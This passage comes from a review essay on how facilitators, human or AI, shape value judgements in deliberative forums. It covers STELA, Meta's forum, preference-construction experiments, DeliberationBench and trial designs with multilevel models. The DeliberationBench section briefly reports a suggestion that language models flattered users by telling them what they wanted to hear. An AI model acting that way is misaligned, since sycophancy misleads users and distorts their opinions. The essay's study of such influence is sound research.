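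The study shows that groups can handle value conflicts in a complex way without much guidance. It does not show that they do so as often as facilitated groups, because it included none. The score also describes only how a group talked. Members could discuss both sides with great subtlety and then all conclude that privacy always takes priority.

Learning can also lead people to see less conflict between values. The Queensland jurors at first saw the environment and the community as opposed, but later thought the two could be compatible. Good reasons can make a person more pluralist on one question and less torn on another. If facilitated groups became more "balanced" on every question they discussed, even when the case for one side was overwhelming, habit would explain the shift better than learning.

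### Public discussions about AI values

In published exercises on AI values, pluralist-sounding results are easier to find than measured shifts toward pluralism. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Each person first rated six to nine chatbot conversations on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave reasons. Groups of four to six then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes, and each person rated them again anonymously.

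The facilitation was fairly active. A professional moderator, who had helped to write the discussion guide and knew about language models, asked people to explain their ratings and to add thoughts in light of what others had said. The moderator also kept time and managed turns. In the first of the two sessions for each community, participants were invited to say which themes the examples had missed. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conversations and left out those that were plainly harmless or very toxic, so the material itself made answers of "it depends" more likely.

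Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules. These emphasised impartiality far more than the published rules for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2 did. Some rules fell into more than one category, so the 38 rules had 47 category labels. Of these, 10 were "impartial", compared with 1 of 24 for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Participants also wanted a chatbot to admit uncertainty on complex social questions and to avoid making assumptions about its users.

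Such rules describe an AI system that accommodates different users. They don't show that participants weighed several values themselves, because people may want a neutral chatbot simply because they don't trust it to take sides. In the same discussions, several participants took a view of the conflict between kindness and honesty that was not pluralist, insisting that truthfulness should always come before politeness.

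The ratings before and after discussion could in principle show a shift, but the research questions were about which harms people identified and how their rules differed from developers' rules. All the groups also had the same kind of moderation, so even a clear shift would not have shown how much the moderator contributed to it.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 12 researchers who use language models in their work. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response didn't fit. In facilitated sessions of about three hours, they identified the values at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability, and designed ways for users to respond. These included adjusting the model with maps and sliders, and sometimes declining to use it.

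Sliders would let different users get different behaviour, which again suggests accommodation, but they were among the interface elements the organisers had handed out to stimulate ideas. The organisers had also asked how users want to take part in shaping a model's values, which is hard to answer for someone who wants one fixed rule for everybody. The analysis drew mainly on the diaries, notes and designs. The researchers did not systematically code the transcripts, so nobody can say how often the facilitators probed or reframed, or whether a participant's idea followed a hint.

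Meta's forum on generative AI had much less active facilitation because it used Stanford's passive software. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports participants' opinions, before and after deliberation, on the principles that should guide how chatbots deal with users. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses this forum with two other deliberative polling events and finds that participants moved modestly more toward the average than control groups did. Disagreement grew on 9% of the items in the 2023 forum.

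Ratings moved toward the average without an active facilitator. This is the closest evidence in these data of people choosing the middle, and it supports the view that discussion alone can lead them to do so, though the effect was small and the average may not be near the middle of the scale. The ratings cannot show whether the people who moved had begun to weigh more values.

The moral graph elicitation by Klingefjord and colleagues, which used an active chatbot interviewer, was the exercise that came closest to asking about other people's rankings. Most participants accepted the final graph as fair whether or not it favoured their own value. But they judged it only once, at the end, and many might have been just as tolerant at the start.

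### The case for a facilitator effect

No published study seems to have randomly assigned facilitation styles and then measured whether participants became more pluralist. The claim that active facilitation causes such a shift is therefore inferred from facilitators' instructions and from experiments on other outcomes.

The closest experiment is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups with different AI facilitators divided money between charities. Under a facilitator called "Principles", the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower, while the level of consensus did not change. How a group divides the money reflects value judgements about whose needs matter, as well as beliefs about what each charity achieves. The result shows that a facilitator's style can change a value-laden decision without changing measured agreement. It is not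 evidence of a pluralist shift, and an even split would not be either, since dividing the money equally is also an easy way to avoid an argument.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* compared two AI facilitators, one averaging 5.3 turns and 203 words per session and the other 4.0 turns and 144 words. Participants rated their groups as almost equally productive (4.09 and 4.07 out of 5). The study measured participants' experience of the discussion, so it could have missed a difference in pluralism.

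Two results from earlier sections are evidence against a general effect. The reflection chatbot did not bring final ratings closer to neutral, and Farrar and colleagues found no robust difference between active and passive moderators. These results make it less likely that active facilitation reliably moves people to the middle of a scale. But both experiments measured policy opinions, and a person can come to respect her opponents without changing her opinion of a policy, so facilitation may still affect other outcomes such as respect.

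The inference looks strongest for what people say about weighing values. Admitting an exception is easy, the trade-off question almost requires one, and a facilitator who writes "both matter" makes it the polite answer. The inference is weaker for accepting other rankings. A question about why someone might disagree can help people accept other rankings, but they can also describe an opponent's reasons accurately and still find them bad. For views on AI systems that accommodate different users, the organisers' materials may matter more than the facilitator, as the sliders suggest. Participants could not propose a setting in an exercise that asked only whether the assistant should always tell the truth.

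## When a value judgement counts as the participant's own

Even if researchers proved that a question about trade-offs makes people weigh more values, the new judgements could still be their own, as when the man who gave a 9 makes an exception because of the quiet member's story. Treating his first answer as the real one and his second as the facilitator's work assumes that the 9 was already in his head before anyone asked, which psychologists who study choice have found reasons to doubt.

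### Two bets in a casino

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), repeats a story about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second that he calls them as they are, and the third that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on preferences fits the third umpire best. On this constructed-preference view, people often form a preference while answering a question about it. A later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, adds that people may use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Anyone who hopes to uncover existing values has to assume instead that people hold them before being asked, much as the first two umpires assume that a pitch is a ball or a strike before they call it.

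The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still asked more for the long shot.

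People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose between bets and on the sums of money when they price them, so neither answer has a better claim to be the true preference. The economists Grether and Plott ran an experiment designed to discredit the finding that people's choices and prices conflict, but the conflict persisted. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A discussion of values offers no such feedback, because no later event shows a participant that she ranked honesty too high.

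Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a similar pattern in a policy question that also called for a value judgement. They described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People making a choice can go by whatever matters most to them, which is easy to justify, but people filling in a number have to trade lives against money.

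A facilitator can make the same switch by rewording a question. If she asks whether honesty or kindness comes first, people will tend to go by the value they consider more important. If she instead asks how much distress they would accept to avoid one lie, the same people may look like pluralists. She cannot tell from the research which wording brings out their real values.

People may still arrive with some values, however. Slovic applies the view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and a nurse who has given bad news for thirty years may already know what she thinks. The jurors in Queensland accepted the same broad values before they deliberated. People often lack a ranking of those values for a new case, such as an AI assistant's reply to a distressed user. A facilitator can reasonably hope to discover which values a participant already holds, but a participant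 who is asked how they compare in such a case may be working out the answer for the first time.

Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, concludes in general terms that how preferences are elicited matters. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more practical conclusion, that designers of surveys that put a price on nature should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects" who help people build a defensible answer. The philosopher MacLean saw a risk in this kind of help. He argued that a doctor who helps to form a patient's preferences about treatment should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple guidelines to offer. Facilitators likewise have to work out how to help participants form value judgements without dominating them.

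### Four ways to judge a changed answer

On the strictest standard, a value judgement is the participant's own only if the facilitator had no effect on it. This standard rightly rules out the influence of the Yale moderators who argued for the long paper, since their sides were assigned by chance and the students didn't know this. But it would also forbid calling on the quiet member, because several people lowered their ratings after hearing her, even though what she said was relevant. Staying silent would not meet the standard either, because the silent facilitator's group heard mainly from two talkative people. Even the private rating before the meeting is an answer to somebody's question, so no rating is free of influence.

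It seems more sensible to count any change as the participant's own if it came about through reasons they can state and assess. The man who made an exception can say what changed his mind and what would change it back, such as learning that people in shock take in more than he thought. Someone who moved to the middle after "so we agree" could say only that everyone else seemed to agree. This test requires more than evidence that an opinion really changed. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) defines persuasion as a change in the systematic part of a preference, separate from measurement error. After removing that error, a researcher still has to find out whether the participant moved for a reason or to fit in.

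Giving reasons for a value judgement may not show that it is the participant's own, because people can find reasons for almost anything and some answers are easier to defend than others. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to put a price on each. In 41% of cases, people chose the air but priced the computer higher. Slovic's explanation is that a choice calls for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. A facilitator who asks for reasons in front of strangers may therefore hear the most respectable answer. She may also discount the judgement of a participant who is certain that lying to a dying man would betray him but can't explain it any further.

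Organisers could instead require that different competent facilitators get the same result. In São Tomé and Príncipe, groups' priorities varied with the leader they happened to get, which is a good reason to doubt that the priorities were the groups' own. Agreement between facilitators is weaker evidence that priorities are the groups' own, because facilitators can share a fault. For example, many facilitators who learned from the same manual to close with "both matter" could all produce the same pluralist-looking result.

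Groups can also disagree without either facilitator having done anything wrong. One good facilitator might draw out the story of the phone call, and another the story of the father who never asked about his illness. Their groups could then reach different conclusions, each for good reasons. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through.

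Another option is to tell participants exactly how the facilitation worked and ask whether they still stand by their answers. On Stanford's platform, someone may hear a neglected argument from another participant without knowing that the software privately suggested it to the speaker. If she learns this and still finds the argument convincing, the software's suggestion hasn't obviously wronged her. If she took the argument seriously only because an ordinary person seemed to have thought of it unprompted, she can now change her mind.

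This standard fails when the facilitation has also shaped how participants judge that facilitation. A participant who has spent three hours learning that ethical problems have no single correct solution will probably think the facilitator was right to say so. People also commit themselves as they speak. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that every contribution becomes part of a procedure's history. The speaker can reinterpret it a little but can't take it back. By the end of the day, she may endorse her view mainly because she has spent hours defending it.

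Another reason to ask participants again some weeks later is that some changes may appear only after the session, and participants can hardly decide whether to stand by a change that has not happened yet. Sanchini (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, reports an experiment on moderators in which some effects of deliberation were delayed in this way.

These standards fail in different situations, so organisers can use them together. If a participant can explain a change in her judgement and still accepts it after learning how it came about, she has a good claim that the new judgement is her own. The claim would be stronger if facilitators with different training produced similar results, which researchers can test by assigning facilitators at random. Facilitators cannot avoid influencing participants entirely, and trying to do so is not worthwhile.

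### Six models and 65 proposals

Organisers can also compare a change with what happens in a deliberative process that people already trust, without asking participants for their reasons. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls in this way to judge the influence of language models. It takes 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Some proposals concerned taxes, energy and voting, but more than half came from Meta's forum on generative AI and concerned how chatbots should behave. All were policy opinions, though a few were close to value judgements, such as whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

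The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters were to explore their own views on the topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking with the model.

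Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average change after the conversations with its average change in the original poll. The changes were positively associated for the proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). If every proposal is treated as an independent observation, these p-values correspond roughly to a correlation of a little over 0.4 for each set, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. At that strength, the poll results would account for less than a fifth of the variation between proposals.

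The real uncertainty is probably greater, because proposals on the same topic resemble one another. Three, for example, are about ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both sets of averages weakens the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be stronger.

They found no association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), and concluded that discussing the topic had caused the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because only about 85 people per topic talked about travel, compared with about 255 who discussed the policy. The travel groups' averages were therefore noisier, and an association would have been harder to detect.

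Unlike the polls, the conversations did not reduce disagreement. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points. After the conversations with models, the partisan gap had not narrowed and the standard deviation had risen by about 0.1, though this rise was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference, but did not confirm this. If they are right, some people may have moved in the same direction as poll participants because the model flattered them.

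The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. This similarity offers limited reassurance because all six may lean the same way. Hewitt and colleagues cite research showing that the political biases of language models are highly correlated.

### How far to trust a deliberative poll

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the benchmark assumes opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. Supporters of the polls can point to research, cited in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, in which participants reached considered judgements even on highly contested issues. Anicker's study of the Europolis poll, however, gives reasons for caution.

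Independent experts drafted the Europolis briefing, and other experts and politicians from every political group in the European Parliament commented on it over three rounds. Even so, Anicker found that 32 of the 33 arguments in its list of options for legal migration were about costs, economic benefits and the need for workers. The briefing stated that how far migrants should adapt to their new societies was beyond its scope. A participant could study both sides carefully and come to judge migrants by their economic usefulness, having seen hardly any moral arguments. A chatbot that supplied the missing arguments might move people in a different direction from the poll, and would then score worse on the benchmark.

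The participants did not argue much either. Bächtiger and Gerber examined four of the 25 small groups, chosen because their members disagreed, and found almost no sustained disputes. Anicker thinks the moderator's role helps explain this. Participants mostly address the moderator, who has to respond but may not call an argument right or wrong. The easiest response is to acknowledge each statement as an opinion the speaker is entitled to hold, so nobody has much reason to defend or attack the statement.

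Anicker's evidence is limited. He studied only four groups from one poll and did not measure whether the briefing changed anyone's opinion. People who don't argue aloud may also still be deliberating in their heads, as Goodin proposed. But Anicker does show that a procedure can look scrupulously balanced and still leave out whole classes of argument, so the benchmark's assumption is unsafe for any poll whose materials nobody has checked.

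Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. Experts have to choose what goes into a briefing, and the idea of legitimate influence behind the polls comes from Western liberal traditions. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that they must assume another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in much the same way. They do not want developers to aim for a perfect correlation, since a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments.

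The benchmark is therefore most useful for flagging cases that need investigation, such as a chatbot that moves users against the polls on privacy questions in a direction that benefits the company that made it. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular participant's judgement is her own. It compares averages, so it can't distinguish someone who found a good reason from someone who gave in to pressure and moved the same way.

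### The dispute over neutrality

Using deliberative polls to judge other kinds of facilitation also assumes that the polls' passive moderators are neutral. The argument is that a moderator who contributes nothing to the content cannot have supplied anyone's answer. Sanchini's experiment offers some support. It dealt with reproductive genetics, which is closer to value judgements than the subjects of most research on facilitation, and the participants were students whose initial attitudes matched those of the general population. Moderation style significantly influenced the outcome, and participants tended to prefer a passive moderator. Sanchini concludes that experts fall short of deliberative ideals if they actively help people form their preferences or interfere on the basis of superior knowledge.

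However, participants can like a moderator who is not neutral. Even Sanchini's passive moderator is supposed to make sure that nobody dominates. A moderator who only kept time would leave differences in confidence and status as they were. On Stanford's platform, men spoke longer than women even though everyone had an equal right to speak. If a surgeon and a hospital cleaner discuss painful truths in front of a silent facilitator, the group may hear mostly from the surgeon. Its conclusion would then partly reflect the hospital's hierarchy, and the facilitator would have allowed that.

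Landwehr defends impartial intermediaries who carry out tasks such as securing inclusion without taking a side. Moore (2012) describes a tension between enabling a discussion and controlling it. This tension is hard to avoid. For example, a facilitator who interrupts the surgeon to bring in the cleaner enables one person to speak by controlling another.

She also has to decide which inequalities need correcting, and she has only her own judgement to rely on. The surgeon may be speaking more because he has given bad news hundreds of times, which is a good reason to listen to him. If the facilitator interrupts him, she assumes that he is speaking more because of his status than because of his experience. She may notice a cleaner's silence sooner than that of a religious participant who expects ridicule. She has to make a similar choice about which missing views to raise, since a meeting never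 has time for all of them.

Part of the dispute is about what "neutrality" means. Anicker cites research on mediation in which the word covers taking no side, taking each side in turn, and upholding general values such as respect. A facilitator who helps the surgeon make his best case and then does the same for the cleaner is neutral in the second sense but not the first, so two observers could agree on what she did and still disagree about whether she was neutral.

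Both objections are sound, so a facilitator cannot become neutral just by doing less or more, but she can limit her own discretion. For example, she might announce at the start that she will call on anyone who has been silent for ten minutes, apply the rule whichever side it helps, and let the group vote to change it. Someone still has to choose the time limit, and that choice may affect the result, but participants would know the rule before they knew whom it would favour and could object in time. Organisers can publish an AI facilitator's complete instructions, as Li and colleagues did for their reflection chatbot, but participants would also need the transcripts to check whether the model had followed them.

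## Study designs that separate facilitator influence

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the briefing, the other participants and the facilitator. Answering the same questionnaire twice also changes some answers. To isolate the facilitator's effect, a researcher has to compare groups that differ only in how they are facilitated.

### Five kinds of group

An organiser could randomly assign people to five conditions and ask them how often an AI assistant should tell a distressed user a painful truth. The average changes in this table, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented.

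| Condition | Average change | What the difference from the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Two surveys only | +0.1 | (The effect of answering twice, and of any news in between) |
| Surveys and briefing | +0.5 | Information: 0.4 |
| Surveys, briefing and discussion without a facilitator | +0.8 | Peers: 0.3 |
| The same, with a passive facilitator | +0.9 | Having a passive facilitator: 0.1 |
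| The same, with an active facilitator | +1.4 | Active instead of passive style: 0.5 |

An organiser who ran only the last condition would report a rise of 1.4 points, but only 0.5 points of that is due to replacing a passive facilitator with an active one.

Each difference is the effect of adding something to what the groups already had. Without a briefing, people would probably tell one another some of the facts in it, and peers would seem to matter more. A facilitator can also influence people through their peers, as when she calls on the quiet member, whose story then changes other people's ratings. The 0.5-point difference should include such changes if they would not have happened under a passive facilitator.

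*Beyond Polarization* shows why organisers need the survey-only condition, even though dropping it may look like an easy way to save money. In Meta's forums on virtual worlds in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, control groups answered the same policy questions twice without any briefing or discussion. The variance of their answers still fell, by a median of 6.8% in 2022 and 5.8% in 2023. Among people who took part in the 2022 forum, it fell by only 4.0%. Without the control group, a researcher would have credited the discussion with making participants' views more alike, although the views of people who only answered the questions twice converged more.

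The control group also shows how much of the change in rank order, measured with Kendall's tau, came from the discussion. In 2022, the median tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385. Participants had the lower tau on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so the effect was consistent, but it was small. The 2022 medians mean that 37.6% of pairs swapped places among participants and 35.2% did in the control group, so most of the reordering did not come from the discussion.

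Organisers can separate a facilitator's influence from that of her instructions by giving some groups only the instructions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups picked the best city for an imaginary sporting event by pooling facts that different members held. Some groups had no facilitator, some received a single message urging them to share information, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator increased information sharing by drawing in the least engaged members. The task had a best answer, so the experiment measured neither policy opinions nor value judgements. The single message would suit a discussion of values equally well, and if it had the same effect as a facilitator, organisers could give participants printed instructions instead.

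### Style, identity and prior views

A facilitator may influence a group through what she does, who she is or what she thinks about the question. If one person leads all the active groups and another leads all the passive ones, a difference between the groups could come from any of these. The active facilitator might be warmer, or she might believe that honesty always comes first and reveal that belief to the group.

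Psychotherapy researchers have long had the same difficulty. *Orthogonal Factorial Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* quotes Kiesler's remark that psychotherapy lies "somewhere in the therapist and his behavior", and cites ten designs that Walwyn and colleagues proposed for separating the two. The main choice is between nested designs, in which each therapist gives only one treatment, and crossed designs, in which each therapist gives all of them.

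Trial organisers often choose a nested design to avoid contamination, where part of one treatment leaks into another, according to *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals*. The design can also be cheaper, because each therapist needs training in only one treatment. Contamination is a risk with facilitators too, because someone who has learned to ask for missing views may find it hard to stay quiet when nobody raises them.

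In a crossed design, each facilitator uses both styles, so her warmth, voice and reputation are the same in each. *How to customize a bona fide psychotherapy for generalized anxiety disorder* describes a trial in which 20 therapists each treat four patients, alternating between two approaches and starting with one chosen at random. Alternating helps because therapists learn as they go. If they all started with the same approach, the other would benefit more from their practice.

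With AI facilitators, researchers can vary identity and style separately. The first experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* gave the same short prompt to three language models. The second used one model with two strategies, "Summarization" and "Principles", and also had rounds without a facilitator. Each group of three went through all the conditions of its experiment in random order, so stable differences between groups cannot explain the results. However, a group that a facilitator has pressed for reasons in one round may keep giving them in the next.

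The share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower under "Principles" and 3.8 points lower under "Summarization". The paper suggests that the facilitators restated splits participants had proposed, which could turn one person's unusual suggestion into everyone's starting point. The analysis was exploratory, and its statistical test does not itself account for similarity among members of the same group. If the researchers applied the test to individual allocations, and the three members of each group fully agreed, a result that just reached p = 0.001 would have a corrected p-value of about 0.06.

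Participants' beliefs about a facilitator's identity can also matter. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested this with a bot that introduced arguments nobody had yet raised about whether to use AI in health care. Different groups saw the bot labelled "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)". It widened the range of arguments even when its label disclosed that it was AI. The software was the same throughout, so differences between the groups should reflect how the bot was presented. Messages from a "moderator" also appeared in orange, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the title from that of the colour.

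Facilitators' prior views are harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign sincere beliefs. Spada and Vreeland assigned the side that moderators argued for, which tests the effect of expressing a view. To study views that facilitators keep to themselves, a researcher should have them fill in the participants' questionnaire before they meet any group, and assign facilitators from both sides to each style. The researcher can then test whether groups move toward their facilitator's view, and whether they move further when the facilitator is active. This test needs many facilitators, because with only six, the correlation between their views and their groups' results would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

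Facilitators also have preferences about how to facilitate. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* warns that a therapist's preference for a treatment, known as allegiance, may affect the treatment's quality and outcome. Similarly, a facilitator who thinks passive facilitation is a waste of time may do it badly, so researchers should also record each facilitator's preferred style.

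### A model with facilitators and groups

People in the same group tend to resemble one another afterwards, and so may groups that had the same facilitator. A multilevel model has a separate term for each of these:

yᵢⱼₖ = α + βxᵢⱼₖ + δsⱼₖ + uₖ + vⱼₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

The small letters identify person *i* in group *j* under facilitator *k*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The person's rating after the discussion |
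| x | The same person's rating before it |
| s | The facilitation style: 1 if active, 0 if passive |
| α | The expected final rating for someone who started at 0 in a typical passive group |
| β | The difference in final ratings that goes with a one-point difference in first ratings |
| δ | The style effect: how much higher final ratings are under active facilitation, for people with the same first rating |
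| u | How far this facilitator's groups tend to end above or below other facilitators' groups, after allowing for style and first ratings |
| v | How far this group ends above or below the same facilitator's other groups, after the same allowances |
| e | Everything else about the individual's answer, including carelessness |

The model treats *u*, *v* and *e* as random amounts that average zero, and the researcher estimates how much each varies. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* uses a simpler version, with a therapist term but no group term or earlier score, to simulate trials in which the treatment has no effect.

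To estimate *u* and *v* separately, a researcher needs facilitators who lead at least two groups each. If each facilitator leads only one, the researcher can't tell whether an unusual result came from the facilitator or from the people who happened to be in the group.

### Six facilitators and 24 groups

A hypothetical trial divides 192 people into 24 groups of eight and assigns 12 groups to each facilitation style. Within each style, the final ratings have a variance of 1 after adjustment for first ratings. Facilitators account for 0.04 of this variance, groups for 0.06 and individuals for 0.90. Because the variance is 1, the style effect δ is in standard deviations, like Cohen's d.

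A researcher who ignored the groups and facilitators would treat each style as 96 independent people. The standard error of the style difference would be

√(1/96 + 1/96) = 0.144

Now suppose the design is nested, with three facilitators for each style and four groups for each facilitator. The variance of one style's average is the sum of three parts, each divided by the number of facilitators, groups or people behind it:

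0.04/3 + 0.06/12 + 0.90/96 = 0.0133 + 0.0050 + 0.0094 = 0.0277

The two styles have different facilitators and participants, so their variances add up, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.0277), or 0.235.

Facilitators cause only 4% of the variation between individuals but almost half of the uncertainty in each style's average, because there are only six of them. If the styles had the same effect, a researcher who used the standard error of 0.144 would still find a significant difference about 23% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even the standard error of 0.235 understates the uncertainty, because six facilitators give a poor estimate of how much facilitators vary. An exact 95% margin of error would be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.65.

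Doubling the number of groups with the same six facilitators would reduce the standard error to 0.203. Doubling the number of facilitators with the same 24 groups would reduce it almost as much, to 0.205, without any extra participants. With only three facilitators per style, the standard error could never fall below √(2 × 0.04/3), or 0.163, however many people took part.

In a crossed design, each of the six facilitators leads two active and two passive groups. Her *u* then adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out of the difference:

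√(2 × (0.06/12 + 0.90/96)) = √(2 × 0.0144) = 0.170

This calculation assumes that changing style has the same effect for every facilitator. If active facilitation raised ratings by 0.4 for three facilitators and lowered them by 0.4 for the other three, the average effect would be zero, and a report of "no style effect" would be wrong about all six.

To allow for such differences, the researcher adds a term *wₖsⱼₖ*, where *wₖ* is the difference between facilitator *k*'s style effect and the average one. If style effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 among facilitators in general, their variance is 0.09, and the standard error becomes √(0.0288 + 0.09/6), or 0.209. The researcher can leave out this extra uncertainty when drawing conclusions only about these six facilitators, but not when recommending a style to others. *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy,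 graded exercise*, the analysis plan for a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, similarly lists variation in outcomes between therapists separately from variation in treatment effects between doctors.

### Persuasion at 339 tables

Esterling and colleagues used random seating to measure how much people at the same table persuade one another. On 26 June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent a day discussing how to reduce the federal deficit. The organisers shuffled numbered cards to decide who sat where, usually ten to a table. The analysis covers 2,793 people at 339 tables, who rated six policy proposals, such as cutting defence spending or taxing the very wealthy.

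In simplified form, the model is

second answer = constant + β₁ × first answer + β₂ × initial ideology + Δθ + Δζ + error

Initial ideology is a person's position on a left–right scale, which the researchers estimated from several answers. Δθ is a shift along that scale that affects many proposals at once. Δζ is a shift on one proposal that ideology does not explain. Both count as persuasion, and separating them from measurement error changed the results. When the researchers applied an earlier method to the raw answers, the table's make-up had a significant effect on two of the six proposals, and on none after correction for multiple tests.

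People at more conservative tables became more conservative, and people at more liberal tables became more liberal. But conservatives did not become especially conservative among other conservatives, nor liberals among other liberals, so the tables did not polarise. People at the same table also moved together on particular proposals, whatever their ideology. The main results held in a replication with data from a 2007 event on health policy in California.

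The shift along the left–right scale is easier to attribute to peers than the shared movement on single proposals. Chance decided how conservative each table was, so moderators' habits could not systematically explain the left–right shift. But each table had its own moderator, and although moderators were trained to keep their opinions out of the discussion, one might explain a sales tax unusually well. If her whole table then came to favour the tax, this would appear in the model as persuasion among the participants. Esterling and colleagues warn researchers not to introduce influences that reach some groups but not others, because the model's estimates would include those effects too.

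They also argue that conformity cannot explain the results, because people filled in the final questionnaire privately. This argument is not decisive, since the students in Geneva also answered privately and some still seemed to follow their group. To separate the effect of the moderator from that of the table, organisers of a similar event could have each moderator lead several tables on different days.

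### Evidence from inside the meeting

Random assignment shows whether a facilitation style had an effect, but to explain the effect, researchers need to know what the facilitators did. Therapy trials use manuals that list which behaviours are mandatory, optional and prohibited. A script for active facilitators could likewise require one request for a missing view, allow follow-up questions and forbid praise for one side.

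In a trial that randomly assigns groups to active or passive facilitation, observers can check recordings against the facilitators' scripts. If active facilitators asked nine probing questions an hour and passive ones asked eight, the trial barely compared two styles, and finding no difference would be weak evidence that style has no effect. The researcher should still report results for all groups by assigned style, with the checks beside them. Some facilitators may have strayed from their scripts because their groups were difficult, and leaving those groups out would undo the random assignment.

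People who code transcripts should not know which facilitation style a group had or how its members' ratings changed. A facilitator's words usually reveal her style, so one team can score the participants' remarks with her turns removed, while another traces her interventions in the full transcript.

A study that analyses only what participants say can miss how the facilitator influenced it. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analysed 75 hours of online discussion about Iraq, trade and other policy questions, with 264 participants in 15 groups. Three people coded each statement for the quality of its justification and the person it addressed, and they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the four issues he modelled, each justified argument from a more liberal member was associated with a shift in opinion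 of 0.21 to 0.34 points in a liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative members were associated with smaller shifts in the other direction, which were statistically significant on three issues. Gains in knowledge barely predicted opinion change.

Westwood removed all statements to and from the moderators. If a moderator had asked one participant to answer another by name, Westwood would have credited the resulting argument only to the participant who made it.

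*Beyond Polarization* also links arguments to opinion shifts, using the 2021 poll of young Americans in which men spoke longer than women. A language model scored 6,232 statements for support for the policy under discussion, use of examples or anecdotes as justification, and novelty. A one-point rise in a room's average expressed support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a 1.6-point shift in opinion toward the policy, on a scale from 0 to 10. The shift was 1.2 points among people who said nothing about that policy, so the effect of speaking on speakers' own opinions can't fully explain the result.

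The link between support and opinion change was stronger in rooms with better justification, but novelty made no detectable difference. The study therefore suggests that facilitators should concentrate on asking for reasons and examples. That is plausible, but the gap between the estimates for justification and novelty could be due to chance. The change of opinion may also have led to the arguments, if people changed their minds while reading the briefing and then argued for their new view. An automated moderator ran every room in the same way, so the study could not compare facilitation styles. To test the advice, researchers would have to assign some facilitators to ask for examples and others not to.

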